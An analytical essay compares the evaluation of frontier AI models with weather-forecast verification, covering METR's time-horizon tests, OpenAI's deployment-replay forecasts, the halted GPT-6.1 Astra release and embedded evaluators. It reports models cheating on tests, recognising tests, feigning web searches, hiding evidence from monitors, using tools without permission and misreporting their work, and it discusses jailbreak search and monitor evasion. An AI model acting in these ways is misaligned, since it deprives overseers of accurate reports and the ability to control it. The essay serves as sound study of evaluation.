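Models also improve until a benchmark can't separate them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and its answer key is wrong for four. A model that solved every problem would score 96, so a score of 99 would suggest that the model had learned the key's mistakes. Two very good models might score 93 and 95, but a two-point gap on 100 problems could easily be luck.

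METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses a measure that leaves more room for scores to rise. It gives a model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

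In June 2026, METR ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often got through tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the tasks ruled out. METR calls this cheating and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

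METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The middle one is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

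Weather evaluators also disagree about ground truth. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis gave different winners for record heat, but both estimate the same temperature, and a weather model can't tamper with the measurements. METR's three figures, by contrast, measure different things. A customer who wants the work done as agreed should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know how long a task the model could manage if it couldn't cheat has to guess how the attempts in which it cheated would otherwise have gone. A security expert might be most interested in the cheating itself, since the ability to get round a test is also useful for hacking.

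METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, and a trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it.

### Models can recognise a test

A weather model receives the same kind of input in a trial as in service, but a language model's test often looks nothing like ordinary use, and the model may behave differently when it detects the difference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, measured how obvious that difference is.

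They gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of that model's work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

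Although a model that can spot a test won't necessarily behave differently in one, Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how someone might be monitoring or grading it. These appeared in 62 to 76% of the records from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's actions in alignment tests. A good result on these tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, as a good result in a simulator is for pilots.

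### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues propose something close to a parallel run. They take real conversations between users and the current model, automatically stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. No user sees these replies, but graders check them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on its real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

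The method makes the conversations much less recognisable as tests. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The researchers scored their forecasts with a proper score. If the forecast rate is *p* and the observed rate is *f*, the score (lower is better) is

−[*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The baseline, the simplest available, assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The table shows five of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

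| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (baseline) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecasts were more accurate than the baseline for the first three and less accurate for the other two. Across all 20 kinds, they beat the baseline on 11, but their average score was slightly worse. The method therefore failed the test that every new weather model has to pass, which is to beat a forecast that takes no effort to make.

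The forecasts scored worse than the baseline because of one error. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models had sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for information. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases of this "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, so users encountered the problem about 21 times as often as OpenAI expected. Under the study's scoring rule, a correct figure for calculator hacking would have put the forecasts narrowly ahead of the baseline.

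The method did better when rates changed, which is when forecasts are most useful. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, its GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses past conversations chosen because they provoked bad answers. Across three releases, both methods covered 13 changes of at least half. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, and the existing test seven, about as many as random guessing would get right.

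The study also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a forecaster who repeated last time's rates would probably have got a high correlation.

### Why the forecasts missed

Most of the largest errors arose because the replay software differed from the software that served users. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour should have matched its real rates, but for some kinds they were far off. Without the software difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The kidney model in Toronto failed its silent trial for a similar reason. OpenAI has since fixed its replay software.

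The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the method, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the baseline figures, and correcting them made the method look worse. Their openness about this is a good reason to trust the numbers. But because the final forecasts were registered after the release, they are slightly weaker evidence than a hurricane forecast that reaches NHC while the storm is still moving.

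The ground truth is a bigger problem, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5, labelled replies as misbehaviour both before and after release. If GPT-5 misses some kind of deception both times, the forecast will seem accurate. Weather evaluators who face the same risk can check a thermometer. The closest equivalent for OpenAI would be to have people read a random sample of replies, including ones that GPT-5 passed.

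Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. An independent group could publish rough forecasts for several companies' models, but only the companies could check them.

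### Rare failures, agents and attackers

Replay can only find faults that old conversations trigger. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Their audit for new kinds of misbehaviour used about 700,000 real replies and could reliably find anything that occurred in more than about 0.003% of them. In a service that gave 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. This is the rule of three again, but the stakes vary far more than in aviation, because a reply may contain anything from a rude remark to instructions for a weapon.

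Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world outside the conversation. If an unreleased model could send real emails or delete real files during the test, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the response to each action, using records of similar actions and a copy of the original files. They then had a third model pick the real record from a pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked those records and files. That is impressive, but the simulation and the judging both relied on GPT-5.4, which may not detect its own mistakes.

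Software companies already test code on copies of live traffic without sending the outputs to users. *FIRE* (2026) describes a large recommendation system that sends billions of copied requests a day through code that its engineers haven't yet adopted. In 90 days the test programs crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the programs that served users. Bad advice from an AI model would be harder to detect this way, because it isn't as obvious as a crash.

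Companies can also release a change to a small share of users first, which engineers call canary testing. This would have caught the calculator problem quickly, because in 100,000 replies OpenAI would have seen about 35 cases instead of the two it expected. It could then have stopped the release. Canary testing would help less with a fault that badly harms someone the first time it appears.

Both methods measure typical use, but an attacker looks for the unusual request that works. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because the weather doesn't adapt to exploit gaps in their forecasts. Suppose about one in 100,000 wordings of a dangerous request gets past a model's refusals. The model would seem very safe in ordinary use. But someone who tried 300,000 wordings automatically would have a 95% chance of finding one that works, and could then share it with others. The failure rate in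 past conversations would then not predict next week's.

### Who reviews the work, and what do they learn?

People often oversee an agent by reading its account of what it did. This oversight is weak if the account is wrong, and a user who doesn't check the account won't discover the error.

Specialists have struggled too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators knew this because they checked some of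 it, but they were relying on agents with poor judgement to oversee other agents, and had little chance to learn which mistakes they had missed.

Developers also use automated monitors that flag suspicious behaviour. Evaluators can test a monitor as they would a reviewer, by giving it some cases with known answers. They try to get bad behaviour past the monitor and count how often they succeed. METR has done such a stress test with OpenAI. The result applies only to the tricks the testers thought of.

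In weather forecasting, a fall in errors means that the forecasts have got better. For an AI model that may react to its monitors, a fall in detected errors could also mean that the model has got better at hiding them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI shared incidents that included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR took some comfort from this, because the faults were obvious and OpenAI had caught them. It added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release can't distinguish better behaviour from better concealment without deep access to a company's internal systems.

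### A release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*).

Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), drawing on other press reports, reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely than earlier models to mislead people about what it had done. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had kept to more of its restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model was a step backwards on some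 safety measures. OpenAI may still use it as a base for later models.

ECMWF accepted AIFS v2 despite its worse Arctic forecasts because it was better overall. OpenAI rejected a model that was presumably more capable because it was worse on one kind of behaviour. The difference seems right, because a forecaster can compensate for a known error in the Arctic, whereas a user can't easily compensate for an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI could also wait with little loss, since it already had another model in service.

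The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, at least when the fault is large enough to notice and a launch is only weeks away. It does little to show that the tests are accurate. Jain gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model missed it. OpenAI also won't learn how the model would have behaved with real users, whereas a weather service can keep running a rejected model and score it every day.

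OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every ten weeks. ECMWF gave users almost 12 weeks with cycle 50r1 in its final test phase alone, and DWD's forecasters used AICON for six months before it became fully operational. An AI company that tested each model for that long would probably fall behind its competitors before it finished.

The fast release schedule for frontier models still leaves time to check for common faults. Weather services need months to detect a small improvement, but OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts with two weeks of conversations, starting a week after release. It could do that for every model and still have time to learn from the result. Faults that are rare or cause harm slowly take extra months to detect, which the schedule doesn't allow.

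### Who keeps the score?

NHC could score Google's hurricane model because it needed only the forecasts and what actually happened in the storms. An outsider scoring a frontier model also needs the record of what the model did, which the developer has.

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and the results of its safety tests, but the developers choose the tests and how to report them. OpenAI has also let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, though the terms limit what these tests can establish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says that OpenAI didn't change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal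 oversight.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. It found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cyberattacks. The institute has no commercial reason to favour the model, but the model might still recognise a simulated attack as a test.

Apollo Research, another evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model comes too late. It says some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that they depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo gives the Hugging Face incident as an example and concludes that evaluators have to work inside the company.

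Several companies accepted this in September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised to embed independent evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make such evaluators credible. They should control what they write and have no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on their findings. Companies should use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Later in September, large AI companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty other than damage to its reputation.

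Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, since a bank can't choose its regulator or end the arrangement.

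OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their terms differ:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.
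- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and plans a further test of its monitors.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

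Critics say that this falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he offered. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can limit what the assessors see and, in many cases, choose the staff they speak to. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the assessors are well chosen and the work valuable, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise. The criticism seems fair, but the terms are clearly better than METR's in June because the assessors can report a refusal, which makes them harder to silence.

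Funding problems and employees' fear of talking to evaluators could still weaken the arrangement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If employees are afraid to talk, an evaluator working beside them will learn less from them, whereas NHC never needed Google's engineers to speak freely.

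### Can frontier AI have a measurement science?

People who want frontier AI to copy older fields can point to the replay study. It made numerical forecasts, scored them by a proper rule against a baseline and published the failures. Williams and colleagues want developers to put such forecasts in their system cards so that anyone can check them later. A company that did this for every release would soon have a track record, which would be much more informative than a statement that a model passed its tests. Other companies could adopt the same categories and graders, much as WMO has brought weather centres together to agree on how to evaluate learned models.

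Developers may also be able to measure some rare failures by sampling the kinds of conversation where they are most likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemicals and the model fails badly in one in 10,000 of those, or one in 10 million overall. A developer with an archive of 100 million conversations could replay only the 100,000 about chemicals and expect to see about ten failures. It could then correct for the skewed sample to estimate the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are risky and the archive includes the dangerous situation.

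Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, doubt that developers can know which dangers to test for. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Evaluators usually can't test a dangerous act directly, so they test a safer task instead. If the model fails the safer task, they conclude that it couldn't do the dangerous one either. Barnett and Thiergart say this conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every way the model could do harm, that no model failing the safer task could do the dangerous act, and that the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

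They accept that developers, with enough expert help, might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They see no way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. There is some support for the first possibility, since GPT-5.6 Sol found routes through METR's tasks that METR had not intended. Deliberate underperformance is harder to assess, because the model would look like a weak one.

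Predicting future models requires even more assumptions. Developers hope to see warning signs, such as skill at a simpler version of a dangerous task, early enough to stop. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody can predict how large the gap between the warning and the danger will be, or whether there will be a gap at all. A good record of forecasts could build confidence, but in 2024 they noted that none existed and feared that models might become dangerous before there were enough generations to build one. The replay study has since begun such a record for common misbehaviour, but its researchers warn against extending the results to models with very different abilities.

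Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep testing, but they also want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development when the assumptions aren't justified. They say no developer could currently justify the assumptions about models acting alone, so the rule would stop the most advanced work. Whether stopping it is reasonable depends mainly on how likely irreversible harm is, which can't be determined from a record of ordinary mistakes.

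Near misses might help to estimate it, as they do in aviation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI and its accusers have opposite interests in the size of that count. To turn the incidents into a rate, an independent body would need a shared definition of an incident, the number of hours agents had worked, and a way to find unnoticed incidents.
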